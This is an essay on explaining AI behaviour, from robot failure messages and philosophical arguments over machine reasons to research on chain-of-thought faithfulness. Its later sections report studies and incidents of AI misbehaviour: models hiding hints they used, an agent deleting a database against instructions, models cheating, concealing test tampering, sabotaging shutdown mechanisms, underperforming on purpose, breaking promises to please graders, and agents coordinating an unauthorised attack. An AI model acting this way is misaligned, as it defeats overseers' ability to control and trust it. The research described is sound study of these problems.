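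In one study, 186 people watched videos of a robot that had to fetch a screw and put it in a tray. Each person saw three failures, with a different kind of message for each. The basic message stated only that the robot couldn't complete its task. The reactive message came after the failure and named the step that had failed, as in "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw". The proactive message came from software that kept checking the conditions each step depended on. As soon as one no longer held, the robot reported it and said what it would therefore be unable to do.

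The percentages below are of people who then picked the true cause from a list.

| Cause of the failure | Basic message | Reactive message | Proactive message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone had moved the screw bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The caddy was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

An accurate report of the mechanism can mislead people, as it did when the bin was empty. The robot had failed to detect a screw, but 52% of the people who heard this concluded that the bin contained screws the robot couldn't see, compared with 5% of those who heard the basic message. A worker who made this mistake might clean the camera instead of adding screws.

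Trust rose along with diagnosis in this study, from an average of 3.66 out of 7 with the basic message to 4.08 with the reactive one and 4.47 with the proactive one. The proactive message was both earlier and more informative, so LeMasurier and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from the timing. The content probably helped diagnosis more, since people answered the question after the whole video had finished. They never had to fix anything, but choosing the right cause from a list is closer to useful work than rating an explanation.

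These messages explained the failure by giving its causes, which Malle's theory predicts people will look for when something happens by accident. The robot's goal was already clear, and being told that its goal was to complete the kit would not have helped anyone find the fault.

### Predicting the next failure and taking over

To predict when a machine will fail, a person also needs to know what it depends on. A robot's sensors, thresholds and assumptions determine when it will be unable to do what its aim suggests it will try to do. The proactive robot's list of conditions would help with this even if nothing had gone wrong, because a worker could see from it that moving the bin during a search would cause a failure.

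Some direct evidence suggests that explanations can improve prediction. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people answered questions about which tasks a group of AI agents would carry out, and got more right with a new kind of explanation than with an existing one. The researchers think the new kind helped because it presented both certain and uncertain features, which let people predict more accurately whether a task would happen and which one. The study compared two explanations of the agents' behaviour, so it can't show that either was better than knowing the agents' aims.

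Someone taking over from a machine needs similar information, but much faster. If the hospital robot stops in front of the broken lift and a porter has to finish the delivery, he needs to know whether the brakes are locked, whether the robot will start moving again by itself and how to release the box. He also needs to know the deadline, but the robot's other reasons, such as why it preferred one corridor to another, can wait.

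"How" information has been tested less well for helping people work with a system than for helping them find faults. Drivers in Koo's study shared control with the car throughout and never had to take over completely, but their results suggest that leaving information out of a display could be dangerous. Drivers who heard only the accurate message "Car is braking" steered worse. If they assumed that the car was controlling everything else, it might have helped most to tell them what it was not controlling.

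## Does an AI system have reasons to report?

The message "Car is braking" can be true whether or not machines have minds, but "The car braked because it wanted to protect the pedestrian" is true only if the car had that aim, or something close enough to it. Even if the car had no such aim, listeners may like the second message and may drive better after hearing it. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems ever have reasons of this kind, and about how much it matters if they don't.

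### Graff's dilemma

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that post hoc tools for black-box models can't show a model's reasons. He is responding to Zerilli and to Baum and colleagues, who think such tools could. He takes the two main families of theories about what it means to explain an action by someone's reasons, and tries to show that neither fits these models.

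Causal and dispositional theories hold that a reason explanation is true because of states of the agent that caused the action or disposed the agent to do it. But not every inner cause is a reason, because a person who acts for a reason also takes some consideration to count in favour of what she does. Graff finds it unclear how the states of a black-box model could ground that attitude. Suppose that a high debt lowers an applicant's score in a bank's network. The debt affects the output, but acid also affects the colour of litmus paper, and nobody thinks litmus paper takes the acid to count in favour of turning red. Anyone who thinks the network has reasons therefore needs to identify something it has that litmus paper lacks.

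According to interpretative theories, a reason explanation makes sense of a decision by showing how it seemed good from the decision-maker's perspective. Graff argues that this requires the explainer to answer normative why-questions about the decision-maker accurately, and the decision-maker to have recognisable concerns and beliefs. A human loan officer can say that debt counts against an applicant because people in debt often fail to repay, and he doesn't want the bank to lose money. The accurate answer to the same question about the network is that debt was associated with missed payments in its training data, and the concern about losing money is the bank's.

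Graff concludes that it is better to treat the output of these tools as causal explanation, and that talk of reasons may create false expectations and perhaps over-reliance. For example, a nurse who hears that the hospital robot crossed her ward for the sake of a patient in surgery might expect it to call for help if it passed a patient who had collapsed. But the robot's planner only adds up minutes, barred areas and lateness, none of which would make it call for help.

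The objection to causal theories is the weaker half of the argument. Calling something unclear amounts to asking for an account of it, and nobody has a full account of how brain states ground a person's attitudes either. People do have a wide range of related abilities, though. For example, a loan officer who learns that debt doesn't predict missed payments among newly qualified doctors can stop counting it against them. The network will give a different score if someone corrects the debt figure, but it can't consider whether debt should matter. This looks like a difference of degree, and other systems might come closer to the loan officer.

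### The intentional stance

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, asks for much less than Graff does. He relies on Dennett, who distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We take the physical stance when we work out its behaviour from the laws of physics, and the design stance when we rely on what its parts are for, as someone with a diagram of a chainsaw can. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle calculate the flow of electrons through its circuits, but it is far easier to take the intentional stance. The player assumes that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, ranks the legal moves from best to worst, and expects one of the top few.

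Zerilli thinks we can say that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them makes it easier to predict, without settling what underlies them. He applies this to a network that sorts prisoners by their risk of reoffending. Its "beliefs" include the facts about a prisoner and the generalisations it has learned, for example that someone over 21 whose offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness is high risk. Anyone who knew a few such generalisations could predict that the network will rate a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 as low risk.

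Zerilli concedes that the network's desires are "somewhat trivial" compared with its beliefs. A thermostat works to hold a room at 22 degrees when something disturbs the temperature, and a chess program pursues a win. But a risk-scoring network reproduces the responses it learned in training, so describing what it wants is close to describing what it does.

Predictive success is also a risky test of what moved a system. Suppose the hospital trains a network to choose its robot's routes. Staff notice that the robot enters barred wards with urgent blood and conclude that it is trying to deliver urgent blood on time. In fact it responds to red boxes, which the blood bank uses for most urgent blood. In 1,000 deliveries for which a barred ward is the quicker route, this happens:

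| Cargo | Deliveries | What the robot does | What staff expect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent, red box | 190 | Crosses | Crosses |
| Urgent, white box | 10 | Stays out | Crosses |
| Routine, red box | 10 | Crosses | Stays out |
| Routine, white box | 790 | Stays out | Stays out |

The staff are right 980 times out of 1,000, so the aim is real enough by Zerilli's test. Then the blood bank runs out of red boxes and packs everything in white ones, and the robot takes the slow route with all the urgent blood.

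A defender of the intentional stance could say instead that the robot wants urgent blood to arrive on time and believes that red boxes contain it. This predicts all 1,000 deliveries, but so does the plain statement that red boxes cause the robot to cross. The two explanations lead people to expect different things next. A porter would give up a false belief about the boxes once somebody corrected him, whereas the network will go on responding to red until somebody retrains it.

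Zerilli accepts that an explanation without the language of belief would do just as well if it were equally short and predicted equally well. One of his examples is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. "It believed that snow indicates a wolf" and "snow raised the score for wolf" describe the same mistake. People therefore lose little by following Graff's advice to talk about causes when they explain a classifier.

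Zerilli also describes a case that supports Graff's point about normative questions. A system found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover. Someone could know that the system "believed" this and still not know what to make of it. These patients probably recovered more often because hospitals treat them more aggressively, but the correlation alone couldn't reveal that. A doctor who mistook the system's belief for a medical judgement might have sent them home.

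### Planners and language-model agents

Graff's article is about black-box models, and the hospital robot's original planner isn't one. The planner's deadline is stored in its software, and lateness literally counts in favour of crossing, because it adds penalty points to the other route. An engineer can therefore accurately answer at least one normative question, which is why the robot crossed despite the ban. Breaking the ban added fewer points than the delay would have, though only the people who chose the penalties can defend their size.

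In his 2026 doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff takes a broader view that would cover planners too. He draws on Wittgenstein to argue that no AI system, now or in the foreseeable future, has moral reasons, because such systems don't share our "form of life". According to Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff*, he holds that people can make moral choices because they belong to a community whose members learn from each other and hold each other responsible.

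Graff is still open to building machines that handle moral considerations. He thinks that in limited domains a system could respond to the morally important features of a situation without having reasons, and he has designed a formal model of such a system, with fixed moral rules whose weights it can learn from human input. A nurse could inspect and challenge the rules and weights of a robot built this way without having to decide whether they were the robot's reasons.

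It is harder to say whether language-model agents have reasons to report. They are black boxes, so Graff's argument seems to apply to them. But unlike a risk-scoring network, a language model can keep answering normative why-questions. If it runs the hospital's deliveries and the nurse asks why a deadline should outweigh a ban, it may tell her about blood loss, and then about why lives matter more than rules, which are both recognisable concerns. However, Graff requires the answers to be accurate about the decision-maker, and models learn from text in which people give such answers about themselves. We would therefore expect a model to give good answers whether or not the concerns it cites affected its choice of route.

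Some researchers hope to find reasons inside a network instead of asking it for them. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) presents a method that calculates how strongly each neuron supports a proposition, such as that an image shows the digit 2 or that a prompt has a negative tone. The method passes one important test, because intervening on a neuron has the effects predicted from its calculated reasons. This partly meets the causal half of Graff's challenge, because it identifies states that both influence the output and support a conclusion. But Graff was asking whether the network treats the neuron as evidence, and a neuron can be evidence for "this is a 2", as smoke is evidence for fire, even if the network doesn't treat it as evidence.

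### Reasons as commitments

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) makes a separate objection to the double-standard argument's premise that people are as opaque as machines. Peters accepts that people often don't know what moved them, but argues that when they state a reason, they tend to regulate their later thoughts and actions to fit it. As a result, a stated reason can accurately explain later decisions even if it was false for the original one.

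The evidence comes from experiments on choice blindness. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked them to justify choosing it. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Defenders of the double-standard argument cite this as proof that people invent their reasons. Peters points out that when participants later chose between the same faces again, they kept picking the one they had given reasons for. In a similar experiment, people received false feedback about their ratings of political statements. Many adopted the opposite opinion and held it for at least a week, especially those who had justified it.

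Social pressure helps hold people to the reasons they give. If a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience and then ignores experience in her next decision, colleagues will call her inconsistent rather than just conclude that experience matters to her only sometimes.

A post hoc explanation tool has no such effect on the model it explains. Peters points out that if the tool identifies the wrong factor, as Rudin warned that surrogate models can, its report will stay false until a programmer corrects something. Developers also couldn't easily let the tool correct the system. If a simple explanation could determine what the complex model did, they could use the explanation to make the decisions and discard the model.

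Peters claims only that human reasons are sometimes more informative than a machine's, which is wise given the evidence. The experiments show that people stuck to a face or an opinion, but not that they later applied the reasons they had given, for instance by preferring other faces with the same kind of smile. Accusations of inconsistency are fairly rare, and Peters infers from this that people usually do apply their stated reasons. But the accusations might be rare because few people see enough of anyone's decisions to notice an inconsistency. Rejected job applicants, for example, seldom compare their cases with one another. Peters also knows of no study that compares how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions.

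Self-regulation can't make the original report true either. Suppose a porter carried a box through the closed ward out of laziness and then said it was urgent. He may be more careful from now on, and the nurse will be able to predict him better, but she will still have excused him for a reason he didn't act on.

The objection is strongest against a classifier with a separate explanation tool. It hardly affects a planner that reports the rules it used, since the planner's report and behaviour agree. The objection's main assumption may fail for a language-model agent, because the same model writes the reasons and makes the decisions, and it reads what it has written before it decides what to do next. Suppose the agent tells the nurse at nine o'clock that it enters her ward only when urgent blood would otherwise be late. If that sentence is still in its working text at ten, when someone hands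 it a routine box, it may well stay out of her ward because of it.

This constrains the agent less than a commitment constrains a person. The sentence doesn't affect a new session unless somebody saves it to the agent's memory, as the developers of the simulated pedestrians and drivers did with their agents' justifications. Nor does it affect a copy of the model that runs the deliveries on another floor. The agent also loses nothing if a nurse catches it being inconsistent.

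Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, examined whether a model treats its stated reasons as binding. He asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He then pushed the discussion into more moral language and told the model to assume a research finding that conflicted with one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it did not "cleanly own withdrawals". One short answer from one model is very little evidence, and Muhammad's conclusion is suitably modest. Still, it is useful to test whether a model withdraws claims openly, because listeners can't rely much on a commitment that the speaker can quietly drop.

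### Reasons that belong to designers and deployers

People can also regulate a machine's behavior for it. Peters compares one person with one machine and sets aside combinations of the two. If the hospital tells its nurses that the robot crosses barred wards only with late, urgent blood, it can check the delivery records every week and retrain or withdraw the robot after any other crossing. The statement then becomes more dependable, much as a colleague's would, because the hospital can be embarrassed and can change what the robot does.

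Designers and deployers also have reasons in the full sense that Graff requires, so perhaps an AI system's explanation should report theirs. The law offers a precedent. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* points out that officials who have to elaborate on a decision reconstruct the institution's motivations and leave out their own, because the legal question is whether the institution's reasons justify the decision. The paper concludes that black-box AI could plausibly meet this standard if courts judged explanations by something like a Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine's answers from a person's. But a well-written reason would pass such a test even if it had played no part in the decision, so the test is a poor one for people who have to keep working with the system.

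Two recent papers support asking institutions for reasons. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) argue that algorithmic decisions are acceptable only if the people who receive them consider them justified. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, add that a justification has to link the system's behaviour to goals, principles or purposes, all of which a hospital has, whether or not its robot does.

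How well the institution's reasons serve as an explanation depends on what people need the explanation for. Taylor approaches a right to explanation by asking why anyone would want an explanation. People may want to check that a system treats everyone fairly, to find out what they could change to get a different result, or to judge whether its use harms society. For any of these purposes, Taylor argues, an explanation has to identify factors that made a difference to the decision, in a way that suits the person asking.

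One of Taylor's examples best shows how the institution's reasons can be useful. In 2020, British schools cancelled final exams because of the pandemic, and an automated calculation set many students' grades based partly on how students at their school normally performed. Students at weaker schools got lower grades as a result. A student who learned that her school's record had made the difference would know what had happened to her, but not why other people's results should count against her. The calculation contains no reason for that, but the officials who included the school's record could be expected to have one, and she could dispute it.

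The developers of the hospital's trained network had reasons for penalising late blood deliveries in training, and the hospital had reasons for buying the robot. But nobody chose to make the network respond to red boxes, or knew that it did, so nobody can give a reason for it. Because such explanations are hard to extract, and a right to them must be worth the burden of providing them, Taylor would pursue the same benefits by examining outcomes. The hospital could discover from its records that the robot was taking routine boxes across the ward, and stop those trips, before it knew that the colour was the cause.

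In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) is more optimistic about opaque systems in science, arguing that explainable AI can supply public reasons that justify a system's outputs, and that some uncertainty about conclusions is unavoidable even when humans do all the work. Scientists can tolerate that uncertainty partly because they can retest a conclusion on new data, but retesting comes too late for the patients who were on the ward at the time of a mistaken crossing.

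Institutions will answer for their systems only if someone makes sure they do. Baum and colleagues warn that if only a system's developer could be blamed for its decisions, the many companies using it might do so carelessly.

### When knowing why doesn't help

Suppose a patient catches an infection after the robot's original planner sends it through her ward. The hospital shows her the planner's scores, explains why it set the penalty at 20 and accepts responsibility. Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, think she might still suffer what they call hermeneutic harm, the emotional pain of being unable for a long time to make sense of something that happened to her. It is a secondary harm, like trauma after a mugging. They argue that AI makes this harm more likely, and that the risk would remain even if engineers could see everything inside every system.

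Their account comes from psychological research on how people find meaning in events. People have expectations about how things will go and how others should treat them. When an event conflicts with these expectations, people either reinterpret the event or revise them. If another agent caused the harm, they also look for a motive and for someone to hold responsible. Rebera and colleagues quote Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was tortured and murdered under apartheid. She told South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive."

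In one of their scenarios, a self-driving car brakes for a pedestrian on a crossing, calculates that stopping in time would cause a pile-up, and hits her. She can find out exactly why it did this, but she can't accept that anything should have been weighing her injuries against other people's. A justification may not help, because it confirms that the car weighed them.

The scenarios are invented, and Rebera and colleagues do not measure how often people suffer this way. A human driver who made the same calculation would also have violated the pedestrian's expectations, but he could face her afterwards, and she could decide whether to forgive him.

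In another scenario, an AI system rejects a business owner's loan application, and she receives a huge data file that she doesn't know how to open. In a second version, the bank manager invites her in, explains the refusal in detail, answers her objections and suggests other kinds of credit. She may leave reconciled to the decision, even if she disagrees with the bank's criteria, because someone has treated her with respect. But this manager also knows exactly why the bank refused, so the example doesn't show that courtesy can replace an explanation. Rebera and colleagues also acknowledge that keeping people in this role removes much of the attraction of automation.

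A false account can also help someone come to terms with an event. Rebera and colleagues write that, for this purpose, an account must be coherent and fit the person's expectations, and that its truth is secondary. The infected patient might find it easier to live with what happened if she were told that the robot had been saving a life, even if the box held routine samples. A language model could write that account in a few seconds.

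## Are the reasons a language model states the ones that moved it?

A language model can write a comforting account of its decision as fluently as an accurate one, so a reader can't tell from the wording which it is. Many models also produce a chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. A chain of thought can leave out something that influenced the model or include considerations that made no difference, even though it seems like better evidence than a later explanation because the model writes it before the decision. Researchers therefore check it against what the model does when they change something.

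### Planting a hint

In one test of faithfulness, researchers record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask the question again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, since nothing else in the question changed. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 40 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 10 of those cases. Its faithfulness score is 10 ÷ 40 = 25%. The score excludes the other 60 questions because an explanation doesn't need to mention a hint that didn't affect the answer.

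Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a detailed explanation may still be unfaithful. In another part of Anthropic's study, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well, made models exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

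Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. Their faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training method than on its size. Low faithfulness is therefore not inherent to models that reason in text. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency 35.5% of the time, compared with 53.9% for hints that invited them to agree with somebody. Young also describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A hospital couldn't assume that a model that reports one kind of influence will report another.

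Whether people see a model's acknowledgments also depends on which text they read. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. If the hospital robot ran on such a model and the nurse saw only its final message, she would miss most of the acknowledgments. Small differences between models' scores mean little, because the scores depend on how researchers define an acknowledgment. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

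Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a chain of thought is complete or that everything in it mattered. A model could mention the hint alongside three other considerations that had no effect. The test also covers only influences that researchers thought to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports each answer with a different argument. For example, a model might agree that the route through the ward is safer than the permitted route because it is shorter, then agree that the permitted route is safer because it avoids vulnerable patients. Each argument sounds sensible, but the model may just tend to say yes. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful.

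An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful. If a robot's reasoning mentioned the ban in 40% of the cases in which the ban affected its route, the hospital could learn a lot from those cases. But when the reasoning didn't mention the ban, the hospital couldn't conclude that the ban had played no part.

### Training models to admit broken instructions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to report their own violations. After answering, the model receives a further message requesting a "confession", in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. The researchers, quoted in Willison (2026),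 compare this to an anonymous tip line, except that the model can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep the reward for the original misbehaviour.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its chain of thought that exact counts would be hard to ensure. It then wrote the letter and labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)", whatever their real length. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

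OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. Read literally, this is a share of all responses, so the share of violations the model failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be 5.5% (4.4 ÷ 80) if it broke them in 80% of responses, and 22% if it broke them in 20%.

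The researchers think the method works because telling the truth, with evidence, is usually easier than inventing a story that convinces the judge. In one experiment that supports this, they deliberately used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. Nearly all the missed violations came from confusion, as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its own mistake. Confessions would therefore be little help on the nurse's ward if the robot had misunderstood the ban, because it would have nothing to confess. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept and had not yet trained confessions at large scale.

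Training a model to confess could also affect its ordinary work, because the same parameters produce both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into additional parameters that researchers switch off while the model does its main task.

In a confession, a model reports whether it broke an instruction but explains much less about why. If a robot confessed to entering a ward it was barred from, the hospital would not have to search its records, but the nurse would still have to ask why the robot went in.

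### The deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. When he asked why, it said it had panicked.

When a model deletes something and later says it panicked, that reply is weak evidence of why it acted. A model asked to explain itself writes new text based on the conversation so far, including the commands, their results and the user's complaint. A different model could read the same conversation and give the same answer, even though it had deleted nothing. Panic is also a common excuse in the human writing that models learn from.

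The reply also doesn't rule out other explanations. The agent may have misunderstood the instruction, lost track of it in a long conversation, or treated something in the database as a fault it had to repair. Each explanation fits both the deletion and the apology, but the remedies differ. Clearer instructions might prevent a misunderstanding, while an agent that knowingly overrides instructions should not have permission to delete anything.

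Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, found that a model can judge the same action differently depending on whether the question presents it as the model's own. In a game where Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number from unreliable clues, it often cheated by opening the file that contained the number. When the researchers questioned it at the end of the same session, it defended this as legitimate. When they asked it to judge the record as an outsider, it called the same behaviour illegitimate. An agent's explanation of its own conduct may therefore be a poor guide even to how the same model would judge that conduct as an outsider.

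An investigator could learn more by restoring a copy of the database and rerunning the conversation from just before the deletion. Suppose the agent deletes the copy in 30 of 100 runs. If repeating the instruction reduces this to 28, but correcting a misleading error message reduces it to 3, the error message mattered much more than forgetting the instruction. The investigator could use the agent's story about panic to decide what to change, but the evidence would come from the runs.

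### Changing the situation to test a motive

Singh and colleagues used this approach on several kinds of suspicious behaviour. In one experiment, Kimi K2.5 had to improve a fundraising email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client was using the product to monitor and target a population. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning about this use to the email.

The researchers then altered the files to weaken one possible motive at a time. In separate runs, they made the model justify its edits and counted how often it cited each motive.

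| Possible motive | How often the model cited it | Warnings after the researchers weakened it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protecting investors | 100% | 54% |
| Complying with the law | 97% | 56% |
| Ethical concerns | 84% | 35% |

The model cited ethics least often of the three, although removing the ethical problem had by far the largest effect. All three considerations seem to have mattered, so its justifications weren't false, but counting how often it cited each one would have given the wrong order of importance. When the researchers made the model rank its motives, human rights came first. A collaborator who asks an agent for its most important reason may therefore get a better answer than one who asks for all of them.

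Such experiments can mislead if researchers change only one thing at a time. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden reduced the warnings by 6 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. After the researchers removed several stronger influences that had hidden the country's effect, the same move reduced warnings from 19% to 3%.

Another experiment used the chain of thought to explain a surprising result. DeepSeek-R1 found a note, apparently from an earlier copy of itself, saying that the copy had made a test too easy in order to keep models out of autonomous weapons. When the researchers later asked whether anything about the test was suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering 46.9% of the time. When the note came from a whistleblowing developer instead, R1 concealed it 7.4% of the time. An objection to weapons can't explain this difference, because both notes gave the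 same reason.

R1's chains of thought suggested an explanation, because they often included the argument that R1 was the same model as the note's author and should therefore share the author's values. The researchers rejected each sentence that made this argument and had R1 generate another in its place. Concealment fell to 33.0%, which is good evidence that the sentences affected the decision but were not the whole explanation. The stated reasons were partly faithful, but the researchers could establish that only by intervening in the reasoning.

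*Model Incrimination* (2026) also recommends that investigators read the chain of thought for possible motives and then change the environment to test them. Because nobody has an independent record of a model's true motive, the method relies on different experiments supporting the same conclusion.

### Shutdown and survival

The dispute over whether models resist being shut down shows how hard these tests can be to interpret. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials in which thirteen models worked on simple tasks in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the mechanism to finish their tasks. This behaviour could come from a desire to survive, or from treating the task as more important than the shutdown instruction.

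In 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down. The model's reasoning suggested that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the researchers reworded the prompt to make clear that complying with a shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. If a strong drive to survive had caused the resistance, it should have persisted. The model may still have a weaker preference for survival that gives way to a clear instruction, but the original behaviour can be explained without one.

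Other models responded differently. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* describes tests by Palisade Research, the group that had first reported the behaviour, in which the prompt put shutdown above "literally any other instruction". This usually reduced resistance but did not eliminate it, and Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93% to 97%. The ambiguity that seems to explain Gemini's behaviour therefore can't fully explain every model's.

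A model that keeps resisting after an instruction is clarified may still be confused, rather than acting on a survival drive. Singh and colleagues studied a mathematics test in which a document told models that scoring above 50% would lead to their "unlearning". R1 often underperformed on purpose. When the researchers added a sentence explaining that the test was meant to measure its full ability, R1 still did so 34.9% of the time. Its reasoning compared the new sentence with the document and favored the document. More thorough changes reduced the rate to 6.3%. A researcher who had stopped after the first rewording might have wrongly rejected confusion as the cause.

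A better test for self-preservation would be to schedule the shutdown for after the model finishes the task. Interfering with the shutdown would then no longer help the model complete the task, but it would still keep the model running.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Some different motives lead to the same behaviour in almost every ordinary situation. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. A model trying to satisfy the grader and one trying to do what its developers intend will behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these two motives in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by making models believe that the grader rewarded something other than what the developers intended.

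Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers didn't put this information in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise that it was being tested.

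The researchers included the leadership's preference because planting only the grader's preference had produced ambiguous results. A model that learns what the grader prefers may infer that its developers prefer it too and comply for their sake, but it can't satisfy both when the leadership and the grader disagree.

In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. The researchers tested an early and a late stage of a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so these were not the versions customers used.

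| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Comparing the two copies shows that the late model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. Someone who saw only the copy that broke 9% of its promises might have called the model honest. The early model was much less sensitive to the grader, so the dependence apparently grew during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, reports the same pattern in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

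To check the method, the researchers trained three other models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. This makes it less likely that the documents simply favoured the grader. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early model break fewer promises, perhaps because reading so much about honesty made honesty more salient. The difference between the copies is therefore more informative than either percentage alone.

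Højmark and colleagues had another reason not to rely on what models write. In another set of tests, the two stages of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts but reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32%, so they must have taken some of those actions without stating any reasoning about graders.

### Reading the activations

A motive that doesn't appear in the text may still leave a trace in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the text. Højmark and colleagues cite two examples from Anthropic's reports on its models. A monitor that reads activations detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found different internal patterns for environments that were easier to exploit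 for reward and those that were harder. When they suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell.

The Fable 5 result is stronger evidence about motive, because the researchers changed the representation and observed the effect. A monitor that only reads activations can show that a model represents the grader, but the model may represent many things that don't affect what it does.

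In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading a model's activations helps people find the causes of its behaviour. Their software looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary transcripts, edited the prompts and measured whether the behaviour changed. In one case, Google's Gemma model made a programming mistake because some parameters had misleading names. The researchers then gave an AI agent each transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools for reading the model's activations, but none of the tools improved the predictions.

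The tools usually detected both the suspected cause and the behaviour, which were normally visible in the transcript already, but they almost never showed that one had led to the other. On the nurse's ward, a tool might detect that the robot was representing vulnerable patients as it crossed. That wouldn't show whether the robot had weighed the danger to them and gone ahead, or had only registered the sign on the door.

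Karvonen and colleagues point out that safety reports often imply causal claims without stating them. For example, a report that a model saw bypassing its permissions as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have refrained. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive evidence until an experiment confirms them. Most of the behaviours they tested were simple, and the tools might do better with something like deliberate deception, which may have a more distinctive internal pattern. The tools can also suggest a motive that nobody had considered. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* goes further and argues that methods which match internal patterns to everyday categories such as belief are too fragile unless researchers combine them with demanding tests of behaviour.

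Training a model to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change its own behaviour may improve its self-reports. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models this way, and both improved, even on the hint test, which had not been part of their training. This kind of report would be particularly useful to the nurse, because the hospital could check it by running the delivery again with the change she had asked about.

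### Why agents joined the attack on Hugging Face

People investigating a real incident may not be able to rerun it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to establish why the agents did this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

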